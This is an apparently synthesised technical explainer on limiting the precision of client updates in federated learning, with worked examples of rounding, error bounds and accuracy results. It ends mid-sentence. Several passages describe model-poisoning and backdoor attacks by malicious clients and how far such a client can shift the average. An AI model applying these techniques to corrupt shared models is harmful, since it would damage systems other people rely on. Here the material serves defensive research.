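# Limiting the precision of client updates in federated learning: what it guarantees against poisoning and inference

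## What do clients send in federated learning, and who can misuse it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many people or organisations, without collecting the data in one place. Each participant (a client) trains on its own data and sends a central server a list of numbers describing how the model should change. The server combines the lists and sends out an improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term with phones in mind in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). For example, a keyboard can learn to predict the next word from what its users type, while the text stays on their phones.

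*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes two main settings. In one, the clients are between a million and ten billion phones or similar devices, and the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round of training. Google's Gboard keyboard works this way. In the other, the clients are 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that cannot share their records directly.

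In both settings, the raw data stays with the client, which sends the server numbers computed from that data. The server cannot see how the client computed them, so a dishonest client can send harmful numbers. An inquisitive server can also study the numbers it receives to learn about the data. One proposal for dealing with both problems is to restrict each number to one of a few allowed values.

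### One round of training

The server picks some clients and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers called weights. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update. *Federated Learning* (Konečný, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) defines the update as the client's new weights minus the weights it received. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the model. In federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, a client that holds a quarter of the training examples counts for a quarter of the average.

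Take a model with only two weights, currently (0.50, −0.20), and three clients:

| Client | Examples | Share of the average | Update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 | (+0.40, −0.10) |
| 2 | 100 | 0.25 | (−0.20, +0.30) |
| 3 | 200 | 0.50 | (+0.10, −0.20) |

For the first weight, the server computes 0.25 × 0.40 − 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.10. The same sum for the second weight gives −0.05, so the new model is (0.60, −0.25). Every client here is honest, but the updates from clients 1 and 2 push both weights in opposite directions because their data differ, as data on different people's phones usually do.

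A client's update can come from one training step or from many. If the client takes a single step, its update is the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on the client's data rises fastest) multiplied by the negative of a small number called the step size. Anyone who knows the step size can recover the gradient. More often the client takes many steps before reporting, because this reduces the number of rounds. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way. If client 3 goes through its 200 examples five times in batches of ten, it takes 100 steps, and its update is the sum of 100 small moves. The client computes each move at a slightly different model, and the server knows only the first of those models.

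### What a malicious client can do

Suppose client 1 wants to push the first weight down by 3 and leave the second alone. It sends (−12, +0.10), which makes the average (−3, 0). Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum in which every client has a nonzero coefficient, a single malicious client can make the result equal any vector it likes. In the proof, as in this example, the attacker subtracts the other clients' contribution from its target and divides by its own coefficient. An attacker who cannot see the other updates can still send −12, and will miss its target only by the honest clients' contribution.

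The technical literature calls such a client Byzantine, meaning that it may send anything. It may aim to wreck the model's accuracy or, more subtly, to plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that works normally except that it labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. The paper's attacker trains a model that has the backdoor and also does the ordinary task well, then scales up its update so that averaging does not dilute it. One attacker taking part in one round got the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task.

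The same attacker could leave the training software alone and tamper with the data, for instance by swapping labels. This gives the attacker less power. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients to reach 50% backdoor accuracy by altering updates, and 400 by altering data. Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning, since bad data can reach the server only through an update. But data poisoning is difficult for any defence that restricts what updates may look like, because the client runs the training algorithm correctly on bad data, and the resulting update may be no larger or more unusual than anyone else's.

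How often an attacker can send an update depends on the setting. A server that selects from hundreds of millions of phones may pick a given client once or never. If the clients are ten hospitals, a malicious one can attack in every round and adjust its attack from round to round.

The usual defence is robust aggregation, in which the server replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a minority of bad updates can move the result. One such rule is the median. If client 1 sends −12 for the first weight and the other two clients send −0.20 and +0.10, the median is −0.20, a number that an honest client sent. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) uses the now-accepted definition, which requires the output to stay within a bounded distance of the honest clients' average and allows the bound to grow with the disagreement among honest clients. No rule can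 meet this requirement unless honest clients are a majority. Even then, with *f* malicious clients out of *n*, the worst-case squared error is at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) times the variance of the honest updates. For ten clients, that factor is 0.125 with one attacker and 2 with four.

### What a curious server can learn

A curious server follows the protocol but reads everything it receives in every round. A malicious server, which might also send clients altered models, is a stronger opponent. McMahan and colleagues argued that updates will "never contain more information than the raw training data", and will generally contain much less. This is true but a weak assurance, because the raw data are what need protecting. They also give an example of an update that reveals private data. If a model's inputs are word counts and the client sends the gradient, the weight for a word has a non-zero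 gradient only if the client's text contains that word, so the server can see which words the client used. Avent and colleagues state that basic federated learning carries "no formal guarantee of privacy".

If the clients are hospitals, the server might try to rebuild a patient's scan from an update. This is called reconstruction, and it is often done by gradient inversion, a search for data that would have produced the observed update. The server might also try to find out whether a particular patient's record was in the training set (membership inference), or to learn a fact about the whole dataset that is unrelated to the model's task, such as the share of patients over seventy (property inference). *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu et al., 2020) lists reconstruction as possible from a single round with no outside information, whereas membership and property inference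 take several rounds and some outside information. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta et al., 2026) gives the same requirements but says that other clients, as well as the server, could carry out reconstruction.

The failure of one such attack does not show that the next will fail, which is why researchers want a guarantee that covers all of them. The standard one is differential privacy. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for every pair of datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

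P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and an observer learns very little about that person. With ε = 1 it is 2.7, and with ε = 5 it is 148, which is a weak guarantee. In federated learning, the guarantee often covers all of a client's records together, which is stronger than protecting one record at a time.

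This definition does not specify who runs *M*. A trusted server can run it and add noise after averaging. If the server is curious rather than trusted, the client has to randomise its own message before sending it. This is local differential privacy, which applies the same inequality to a single client's message, with *D* and *D*′ being any two datasets the client might hold. The client does not have to trust anyone, but this reduces accuracy because every message carries its own noise. The deployments that Avent and colleagues cite relied on huge numbers of reports, up to a billion in the case of the company Snap.

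### Bits per coordinate

An update has one number, or coordinate, for every weight in the model. Computers usually store each coordinate in 32 bits. A smaller bit budget gives the client fewer values to choose from, because *b* bits can represent only 2^*b* different values. McMahan and colleagues trained a digit recogniser with 1,663,370 weights, which is small by current standards. The update sizes for that model are as follows.

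| Bits per coordinate | Distinct values | Size of one update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | about 4.3 billion | 6.65 MB |
| 8 | 256 | 1.66 MB |
| 2 | 4 | 0.42 MB |
| 1 | 2 | 0.21 MB |

Quantisation replaces each number with one from a small fixed set, and engineers adopted it to save bandwidth. Seide, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *1-Bit Stochastic Gradient Descent and Application to Data-Parallel Distributed Training*, cut gradients to one bit per value while training speech recognisers across many processors. They lost little or no accuracy, provided each machine carried its rounding error forward into the next batch. Two years later, Konečný and colleagues applied quantisation to federated learning, where the bottleneck is the home internet connection. The average American connection then downloaded at 55 megabits per second and uploaded at 19. Their one-bit scheme rounds each value randomly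 to one of two allowed values, with probabilities set so that the result is correct on average. In an image-classification experiment, they sent only one coordinate in sixteen and used two bits for each, which shrank the updates by a factor of 256 and slowed training only slightly.

### What "less information" might mean

Quantising client updates saves bandwidth. Because each message then carries less information, it may also limit what a malicious client can inject and what a curious server can learn. This would be useful because existing defences against the two threats conflict. Robust aggregation generally needs to compare individual updates, while privacy tools such as secure aggregation (a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum) hide them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the server can no longer trace an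 odd update to its sender. A limit built into the message would not require the server to inspect individual updates.

But "carries less" runs together fewer bits, smaller magnitude and more randomness, and a scheme can have any of these without the others:

| What the client does to each number | Bits | Magnitude capped? | Random? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clips it to a fixed range [−B, B] | 32 | yes | no |
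| Adds Gaussian noise | 32 | no | yes |
| Sends only its sign, read as −1 or +1 | 1 | yes | no |
| Rounds it at random to the update's own minimum or maximum | 1 | no | yes |
| Rounds it at random to −B or +B, with B fixed beforehand | 1 | yes | yes |

The fourth row, the one-bit scheme of Konečný and colleagues, shows that a low bit count does little to limit poisoning. The server decodes each message using a minimum and maximum supplied by the client, so a malicious client can declare a maximum of one million while still sending one bit per coordinate.

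The number of bits in an update is also a poor guide to privacy, at least for models of realistic size. At one bit per parameter, an update to the digit recogniser above is still 1,663,370 bits long. An uncompressed image from its training set takes 6,272 bits, so the update is large enough to hold about 265 of them. The bit limit alone therefore does not rule out recovering images from an update, though whether an attacker can do so is a separate question.

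A cap on magnitude directly limits poisoning. If the allowed range is [−1, 1], client 1 cannot send −12, and it can contribute at most 0.25 in either direction to the average for the first weight. A cap does little for privacy by itself, since a gradient scaled down to fit the range still points the same way. It helps indirectly by limiting the noise needed to hide one client's contribution.

Differential privacy requires randomness. If a deterministic rule outputs +1 on one dataset and −1 on another, then taking *S* to be the output +1 makes the left side of the inequality 1 and the probability on the right 0. The condition then holds only if δ is at least 1, which gives no protection. Sending signs without randomization therefore gives no differential privacy, however few bits it uses. Against poisoning, a randomness requirement does not constrain clients the way a cap does. The server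 can reject any message outside the permitted format, which limits honest and malicious clients alike, but it cannot check that a client chose its value at random. A malicious client can therefore send whichever allowed value suits its attack.

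## How does random rounding keep the average correct, and what accuracy does it cost?

When a client rounds a coordinate to one bit, both allowed values may be far from the number it computed. If every client picks the nearer value, small numbers all turn into the same large one, and the average stays wrong however many clients take part. If each client instead picks at random, with probabilities that make its message correct on average, the errors of different clients tend to cancel. Random rounding adds noise, which takes more clients, more rounds or more bits to reduce.

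### Rounding to two values

Fix a range B and take a coordinate x between −B and +B. In two-value rounding, the client sends +B with probability (B + x)/(2B) and −B otherwise. The mean of the message is

B · (B + x)/(2B) − B · (B − x)/(2B) = x,

so the message is unbiased. Its square is always B², and the variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which gives B² − x². Suresh, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Distributed Mean Estimation with Limited Communication*, derived the general form, (max − x)(x − min), for a client that rounds to its own largest and smallest coordinates. The variance is zero at either end of the range and largest at x = 0, near which most coordinates of an update usually lie.

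Suppose B = 0.01 and every client holds x = 0.001. Each client sends +0.01 with probability 0.55 and −0.01 with probability 0.45. The standard deviation of one message is about 0.00995, roughly ten times x. Averaging n independent messages divides the standard deviation by √n, so with 100 clients it is about 0.001, as large as x itself. About 55 of them send +0.01, but that count easily varies by five either way, which moves the average anywhere from 0 to 0.002. In about 13% of rounds the average is negative. With 10,000 clients the standard deviation is about 0.0001, a tenth of x. With ten hospitals as clients it is about 0.003, three times x, so a single round gives almost no information about this coordinate.

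The average of the rounded values is an unbiased estimate of the average of the true values, even when the clients' updates differ, as long as each client makes its own random choice. Unequal client weights reduce the benefit of averaging. In the three-client example of the previous section, updates of +0.40, −0.20 and +0.10 to the first model weight had a weighted average of 0.10. With B = 1, the variance of the rounded average is 0.25² × 0.84 + 0.25² × 0.96 + 0.5² × 0.99 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6, six times the average itself.

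### More than two levels

If the 2^*b* values that *b* bits allow are evenly spaced from −B to +B, neighbouring values are Δ = 2B/(2^*b* − 1) apart. The client finds the allowed values just below and just above x, *l* and *u*, and sends *u* with probability (x − *l*)/Δ and *l* otherwise. The mean of the value sent is again x. Its variance is (*u* − x)(x − *l*), which reaches its maximum of Δ²/4 when x is halfway between *l* and *u*.

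With B = 0.01 and four bits, the allowed values on either side of 0.001 are about 0.00067 and 0.002. The client sends the upper value a quarter of the time, and the standard deviation of what it sends is 0.0006, compared with 0.00995 with one bit. The largest standard deviation for any x falls by a factor of 15, as the table shows.

| Bits | Allowed values | Step (B = 0.01) | Worst-case error, one client | Worst-case error, average of 100 |
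| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0067 | 0.0033 | 0.00033 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0029 | 0.0014 | 0.00014 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0013 | 0.00067 | 0.000067 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.000078 | 0.000039 | 0.0000039 |

Getting a 15-fold improvement from extra clients would take 225 times as many, so bits are usually the cheaper remedy.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Improved Quantization Strategies for Managing Heavy-tailed Gradients in Distributed Learning* that random rounding is also unbiased when the levels are unevenly spaced, with a variance of at most a quarter of the squared gap between the levels on either side of x. To minimise the total error, they place the levels closer together where values are common, with a density proportional to the cube root of the values' frequency.

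### Scaling by the size of the update

A fixed range has to suit every client and every round. *QSGD* (Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues, 2016) instead scales the allowed values to each update. The client computes the norm ‖v‖ of its update v, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. It then rounds each coordinate's magnitude at random to one of the values 0, ‖v‖/*s*, 2‖v‖/*s*, …, ‖v‖, and sends these with the signs and the norm. For v = (0.3, −0.4), the norm is 0.5. With *s* = 1, the client sends the first coordinate as 0.5 with probability 0.6 and as 0 otherwise, so the value sent averages 0.3.

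For an update *v* with *d* coordinates, the expected squared error is at most ‖v‖² times the smaller of *d*/*s*² and √*d*/*s*. For the digit recogniser of the previous section, √*d* is about 1,290. With *s* = 1, the expected squared error may be as much as about 1,290 times the squared norm of the update, but the client sends on average no more than about 1,291 non-zero coordinates. With *s* = √*d*, the expected squared error is at most equal to the squared norm, and an efficient code needs about 2.8 bits per coordinate.

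In practice, Alistarh and colleagues split the update into buckets of, for example, 512 coordinates and scale each bucket by its own largest value. A large coordinate then increases the rounding error only within its own bucket, but each bucket requires one extra number, its scale.

QSGD adds less noise to smaller updates, whereas two-value rounding with a fixed B turns every coordinate into +B or −B, even when the update is all zeros. But a QSGD client reports the norm of its own update, so QSGD, like the one-bit scheme of Konečný and colleagues, does not by itself limit how large an update a malicious client can send.

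### Rotating before rounding

Even with a well-chosen scale, one-bit rounding can be very inaccurate for large models. Suresh and colleagues prove that when each client rounds every coordinate to the smallest or largest value in its own update, the squared error of the average over n clients is at most *d*/(2n) times the mean squared norm of the updates. For the digit recogniser and 100 clients, this bound is more than 8,000 times the mean squared norm. The error can come close to the bound. For example, if an update has one coordinate at +0.71, one at −0.71 and zeros everywhere else, the two large coordinates set the range, and rounding turns every zero into +0.71 or −0.71.

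They remedy this by rotating the update at random before rounding, which spreads the magnitude of a few large coordinates across the whole vector. The client flips the signs of coordinates according to a shared random sequence, then multiplies the vector by a Walsh–Hadamard matrix, a scaled table of +1s and −1s that preserves the vector's norm. The server averages the rounded vectors and reverses the rotation.

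If the update is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the range is ±1, rounding leaves the first coordinate exact and adds a variance of 1 to each of the other three, for a total of 3. After rotation, every coordinate is +0.5 or −0.5, so rounding with a range of ±0.5 adds no error. This is the best possible case. Rotation could also concentrate an evenly spread update, but the random sign flips make that unlikely for large *d*.

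Rotation replaces the factor *d*/2 in the one-bit bound with 2 ln *d* + 2. For the digit recogniser, this cuts the factor from about 830,000 to about 31. With 100 clients, the squared error is then at most 0.31 times the mean squared norm of the updates. With ten clients, the bound is 3.1 times, so the noise could still be larger than the updates. The rotation takes on the order of *d* log *d* operations. It offers no privacy, because the server knows the rotation and undoes it.

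Suresh and colleagues also remove the logarithm by giving common values shorter codes. But rotation keeps all messages the same length, which lets it work with secure aggregation. According to *RATQ* (2019), which proposes a successor, rotation had been the best fixed-length scheme, and its error exceeded the optimum by a factor of order log log *d*, which grows extremely slowly.

Suresh and colleagues prove that for updates of norm at most 1, the lowest worst-case squared error such schemes can achieve is on the order of *d* divided by the total number of bits that all clients send, once that total exceeds *d*. If each of n clients sends one bit per coordinate, this is roughly 1/n. *Collaborative Compressors in Distributed Mean Estimation with Limited Communication Budget* (2026) notes that when clients compress independently, the error scales with the mean squared norm of their updates.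 Similarity between the clients' updates therefore doesn't improve accuracy.

### Choosing the range

Random rounding is unbiased only for numbers inside the range [−B, B]. If B = 0.01, a client with x = 0.03 must clip x to 0.01 and then sends +0.01 every time. If all clients hold 0.03, the average is 0.01 no matter how many clients there are. Raising B to 0.03 removes this bias but triples the noise on every coordinate near zero.

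*Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (2021) gives an example in which clipping moves a model away from its best value. Three clients train a model with a single weight x, and their gradients are x − 4, 4x − 2 and 36x + 6. The gradients sum to 41x, so the best model is x = 0, where they are −4, −2 and +6. If each client clips its gradient to [−1, 1] and reports after a single step, the clipped gradients at x = 0 are −1, −1 and +1. Their sum is not zero, so the model moves away from x = 0 and settles at x = 0.5, where the clipped gradients are −1, 0 and +1 and sum to zero. Widening the range to [−6, 6] avoids clipping at x = 0, but one-bit rounding then gives the average of the three gradients a standard deviation of 2.4 around its true value of zero.

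Clipping can help when clients take many local steps before reporting. In the same example, *Understanding Clipping* found that training with clipping then ended closer to the best model than training without it. During long local training, clients with different optima each pull the model towards their own, and clipping limits how far the most extreme clients can move it.

Yan and colleagues calculate the best range for a given number of bits, b. Their bound on training error contains one term for rounding noise, which grows as the range widens, and one for clipping, which shrinks. More bits make the rounding steps finer and reduce the noise, so the best range is wider and less is clipped. In gradients from a small image classifier, they found heavy tails, meaning that very large values were more common than a bell curve predicts. If values of size g occur with a frequency proportional to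 g^(−γ), with γ between 3 and 5, the best range grows roughly as (2^b − 1)^(2/(γ−1)). For γ = 4, going from four bits to eight makes the best range about 6.6 times wider.

The bound divides the clipping term by the number of clients, as if clipping errors averaged out. This follows from the assumption that gradient values are independent and symmetric around zero. But when most clients have a large value of the same sign, which is when the coordinate matters most to training, their clipping errors add up.

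The right range also changes during training, because gradients usually shrink as the model improves. Ikram, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization in Federated Learning*, describe the simplest solution, which is to set the step from the observed minimum and maximum each time. *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning via Clipped Uniform Quantization* (2024) uses the distribution of the values to compute a clipping threshold that minimises the combined error. Either way, the range depends on numbers the client supplies.

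In *Distributed Non-Convex Optimization with One-Bit Compressors on Heterogeneous Data*, Xiang and Su (2022) have all clients share one range, set by B, and adjust it together. In each round, a client requests an increase if its largest coordinate exceeds B and a decrease if it is below B/2. B doubles if any client requests an increase, and halves only if every client requests a decrease. With small enough steps, the largest coordinate grows by less than half from one round to the next, so doubling keeps up. B also has a lower limit, which falls as training proceeds, so that the range doesn't keep shrinking to match gradients that are already negligible.

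The rule works only if all clients are honest. One malicious client that asks for an increase in ten consecutive rounds multiplies the range by 1,024, and the noise with it. Xiang and Su acknowledge this vulnerability and use a fixed range with clipping in the version of their algorithm meant to withstand attacks. Choosing a fixed range over an adaptive one therefore partly means giving up accuracy for security.

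### How rounding noise slows training

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly moves the model a small step against an estimate of the gradient. Suppose the estimate is unbiased with total variance V, summed over coordinates, and the loss *f* is smooth, meaning that moving the model by some distance changes its gradient by at most L times that distance. If the step size η is at most 1/L, one step lowers the loss on average by at least

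(η/2)‖∇*f*‖² − (L/2)η²V,

where ∇*f* is the true gradient. The first term is progress, and the second is the harm done by noise. Adding up T steps and rearranging gives

average of ‖∇*f*‖² over T steps ≤ 2(*f*₀ − *f*\*)/(ηT) + LηV,

where *f*₀ is the initial loss and *f*\* the lowest possible. A gradient near zero means that training has almost stopped improving the model, so a small right-hand side is good.

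When n clients each send one rounded gradient and the server averages them equally, V is (σ² + ρ)/n, where σ² is the variance from training on random batches of data and ρ is the variance that rounding adds. For two-value rounding, ρ is the sum of B² − x² over all coordinates, which is close to *d*B² when most coordinates are small.

With the best step size, the bound is proportional to √(V/T). If rounding makes V 16 times larger, the server can restore the bound with 16 times as many rounds, 16 times as many clients per round, or four times as many of each. It must also reduce the step size to suit the noise. If the step size stays fixed, more rounds do not reduce the term LηV.

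Alistarh and colleagues prove a similar result for QSGD when the loss is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum. The number of rounds needed to come within ε of the lowest loss grows in proportion to the variance bound divided by nε², or to L/ε if that is larger. Adding clients therefore reduces the number of rounds only until L/ε becomes the larger quantity.

Federated clients usually take many steps between reports. *FedPAQ* (Reisizadeh, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2019) extended the analysis to this case for any unbiased quantiser whose squared error is at most *q* times the squared norm of the update. The average squared gradient then falls as 1/√T, and for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a minimum curvature) the squared distance to the best model falls as 1/T, the same rates as in full-precision training. When all n clients take part, the main noise term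 is proportional to (1 + *q*)σ²/n. If the server samples 100 clients out of 1,000 in each round, the term is almost the same as with 100 clients in total, because only the clients that take part in a round reduce the noise.

The theorem also limits how many local steps a client may take between reports, and coarse rounding tightens this limit sharply. With 100 clients, ten local steps and no rounding, the guarantee applies once T reaches 8,000. With the one-level QSGD bound for the digit recogniser, *q* = 1,290, T must reach about 6.7 million. These are worst-case figures. In experiments by Reisizadeh and colleagues, an image classifier with more than 92,000 weights made progress within 100 iterations using one-level rounding.

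Two of the theorem's assumptions matter for federated learning. The first is that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is seldom true of phones or hospitals. The second is that the rounding error shrinks with the update, which is true of QSGD but not of two-value rounding with a fixed range. With two-value rounding, the noise will prevent the model from settling unless B or the server's step size shrinks as training proceeds.

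### Error feedback

Without randomness, rounding can push training in the wrong direction. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the gradient estimate is +4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Its mean is +0.25, so the weight should decrease. But the signs average −0.5, so sending only signs increases the weight. Two-value rounding with B = 4 always sends +4 when the estimate is +4, and sends it three times in eight when the estimate is −1. The average message is therefore +0.25, the same as the mean of the estimate.

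Error feedback corrects a biased quantiser in another way. The client stores the difference between the vector before and after compression, and adds it to the next update. Seide and colleagues used this method in their one-bit speech training. Suppose a client compresses a vector by sending the sign of each coordinate and the average magnitude. If its update is (1.0, 0.2) in every round, it sends (0.6, 0.6) each time without error feedback. With error feedback, it sends the following:

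| Round | Update plus carried error | Sent | Error carried forward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| 2 | (1.4, −0.2) | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 3 | (1.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.2) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| 4 | (1.4, −0.2) | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.6, 0.6) |

From the second round on, the messages alternate between (0.8, −0.8) and (1.2, 1.2), whose average is (1.0, 0.2).

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this works for any compressor whose squared error on a vector v is at most (1 − δ)‖v‖², for a fixed fraction δ. The main term in the convergence bound after T steps is the same as for uncompressed SGD. Compression affects only a term that falls as 1/T, which becomes negligible after on the order of 1/δ² steps. In image-classification experiments, their method matched SGD while sending about 64 times less data.

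Error feedback can also help unbiased quantisers. If random rounding multiplies the squared norm by up to *k*, standard analysis gives a noise term *k* times larger. Dividing the rounded vector by *k* and adding error feedback moves this factor of *k* to a term that shrinks faster as training continues. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020), which uses random rounding to signs, reports better learning after adding error feedback.

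Error feedback suits ten hospitals better than a hundred million phones, because a client has to store its error until the server selects it again, which can take much longer with so many clients. Error feedback also can't make up for a range that stays too small. If a client's update is 0.03 in every round but it can send at most 0.01, its stored error grows by 0.02 each round. Carrying errors forward also makes each message depend on the client's earlier data, which complicates any privacy guarantee that treats messages separately.

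### BIQ: accuracy instead of unbiasedness

*BIQ* (Gai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops both randomness and error feedback. To encode a number, its quantiser repeatedly halves the interval [−R, R], where the client chooses R and sends it with the bits. Each bit is 0 if the number is in the left half of the current interval and 1 if it is in the right half. After *b* bits, the server estimates the number as the midpoint of the remaining interval.

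For R = 0.01, x = 0.001 and three bits, the intervals are [0, 0.01], [0, 0.005] and [0, 0.0025]. The client sends 100, and the server decodes it as 0.00125, the midpoint of the last interval. A variant, WBIQ, moves the estimate towards one end of the interval according to the proportion of 0s and 1s in the code, which gives 0.00083 here. The final intervals of plain BIQ all have the same width, so it amounts to rounding to the nearest of 2^*b* evenly spaced midpoints, although Gai and colleagues call it non-uniform.

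If numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere within an interval, the squared error of one BIQ message is less than half that of random rounding with the same number of bits (38% at three bits). BIQ may lose this advantage when many messages are averaged. If all clients hold x = 0.001, as in the example, every BIQ message has the same error of 0.00025, so averaging does not reduce it. Three-bit random rounding is off by about 0.001 per message, but these errors cancel in the average, which makes it more accurate than BIQ with more than about 17 clients. When clients hold different values, their BIQ errors also differ and partly cancel. This case is more favourable to BIQ and probably more common.

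Gai and colleagues prove that BIQ converges at the same rates as unbiased quantisers, 1/T for strongly convex losses and 1/√T for others, if its bias is controlled. The strongly convex theorem requires the bias to shrink at least as fast as one over the number of rounds. The bound for other losses contains a sum of bias terms over all rounds, which would keep growing if the bias were constant. To control the bias, they set R according to the norm of the update, so that R shrinks as the updates do. With one bit, BIQ sends only the sign and the server decodes it as +R/2 or −R/2, so BIQ has the same weakness as other sign schemes.

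In the experiments, the server sampled 15 of 80 clients in each round, and every quantiser used three bits. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, compared with full-precision federated averaging when all clients had similar data.

| Method | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | Tiny ImageNet (photos, 200 classes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random rounding | 5.3 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
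| Rounding to nearest | 5.3 | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| FedPAQ with QSGD | 4.4 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| BIQ | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| WBIQ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

BIQ also did much better than ordinary rounding to the nearest value, although the two are nearly the same operation. The way BIQ sets its range may therefore explain more of the gain than the bisection does. The MNIST runs lasted only 30 rounds, so part of the loss there may come from slower progress, and longer training could recover it. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted 2,000 rounds, and random rounding still lost eight points of accuracy.

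### Measured losses from one to eight bits

*FedBiF* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six compressed methods on five image datasets, with ten of 100 clients taking part in each round. Averaging over ten clients reduces independent rounding errors only about threefold. The table shows the accuracy lost relative to full precision, in percentage points, averaged over one even and two uneven ways of dividing the data among clients.

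| Method | Bits sent per weight | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SignSGD (signs only) | 1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| LFL (random rounding) | 1 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| DAdaQuant | 2.2–2.7 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| FedDQ | 2.4–3.3 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| FedPAQ | 4 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
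| FedBiF | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

At one bit, random rounding and plain signs did about equally well on the two easier datasets, clothing images and house numbers. On the other three, random rounding lost 1.6 to 4 fewer points of accuracy, even though LFL also compresses the model that the server sends back, to three or four bits per weight. Four bits did better than one bit on every dataset, but by less than a 15-fold reduction in rounding error might suggest. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy loss fell only from 5.7 points to 5.0.

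DAdaQuant and FedDQ change the number of bits during training, in opposite directions. DAdaQuant starts with few bits, on the grounds that early updates can be rough, and adds more when progress stalls. FedDQ starts with many and uses fewer as the updates shrink. Both sent less data than FedPAQ, but neither was more accurate on any of the five datasets.

FedBiF trains bits directly instead of rounding a finished update. The server stores each weight in three or four bits and sends the model to the clients in that form. In each round, the clients train just one of these bits for every weight, keep the others frozen, and send back the new bit. They therefore train under the restriction from the start. Li and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy, and a small gain on CIFAR-100, which shows that sending one bit per weight need not reduce accuracy. But FedBiF's bits come from training rather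 than from a random choice with known probabilities, so the mean and variance calculations above do not apply to it.

Rounding to eight bits usually lowers accuracy too little to matter. In data-centre training, Alistarh and colleagues reached 76.74% accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection with eight-bit gradients, compared with 77.0% at full precision. In their 2026 survey, Ikram and colleagues likewise describe the accuracy loss from storing model weights in eight bits as negligible, though they expect a minor loss when clients' data differ strongly.

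## How far can a malicious client shift an average of rounded updates?

Honest clients' rounding errors tend to cancel in the average, but a malicious client can choose the direction of its update and repeat it in every round. The range B limits how large that update can be, but honest updates are usually much smaller than B, so a few attackers can outweigh many honest clients.

### The limit on one client

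Suppose n clients count equally in the average, and each uses two-value rounding with a range B that the server fixed beforehand. A client that computes x for some coordinate and rounds it honestly adds x/n to the average in expectation. A malicious client can add either −B/n or +B/n, because the server rejects anything else. It can therefore shift the average from its honest expectation by at most

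(B + |x|)/n,

which it achieves by sending the value whose sign is opposite to that of x. Since |x| is at most B, the shift never exceeds 2B/n.

In the three-client example at the start, one client pushed a weight down by 3 in a single round by sending −12. With B = 0.01 and 100 clients, an attacker that always sends −0.01 contributes −0.0001 to the average each round. It would need 30,000 rounds to push the weight down by 3, even if the other clients' updates never counteracted it.

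The bound depends on the range, not on the number of bits. It also assumes that the server weights all clients equally. If the server instead weights them by the number of training examples they report, a client that claims to hold half of all examples can shift the average by (B + |x|)/2, however many other clients take part.

The bound holds only if the server rejects values outside the range, and it cannot check for them directly if encryption hides the individual messages. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *MUD-PQFed*, trained a digit recogniser whose clients sent each of its 24,330 weights as −1, 0 or +1. In five of the rounds, five of the 25 clients replaced 600 of these values with random choices from the same three, and accuracy did not suffer. When a single client instead added 50 to each of the same 600 values, accuracy fell sharply. The first result is little evidence about deliberate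 attacks, because random values largely cancel out, diluting the honest clients' updates without pushing against them.

### How few attackers can reverse the average

Return to the example with B = 0.01, 100 clients and an honest value of x = 0.001. An honest client's expected contribution is only a tenth of B, but a malicious client can send −0.01 every time, which cancels ten honest clients on average. With ten attackers, the expected average is

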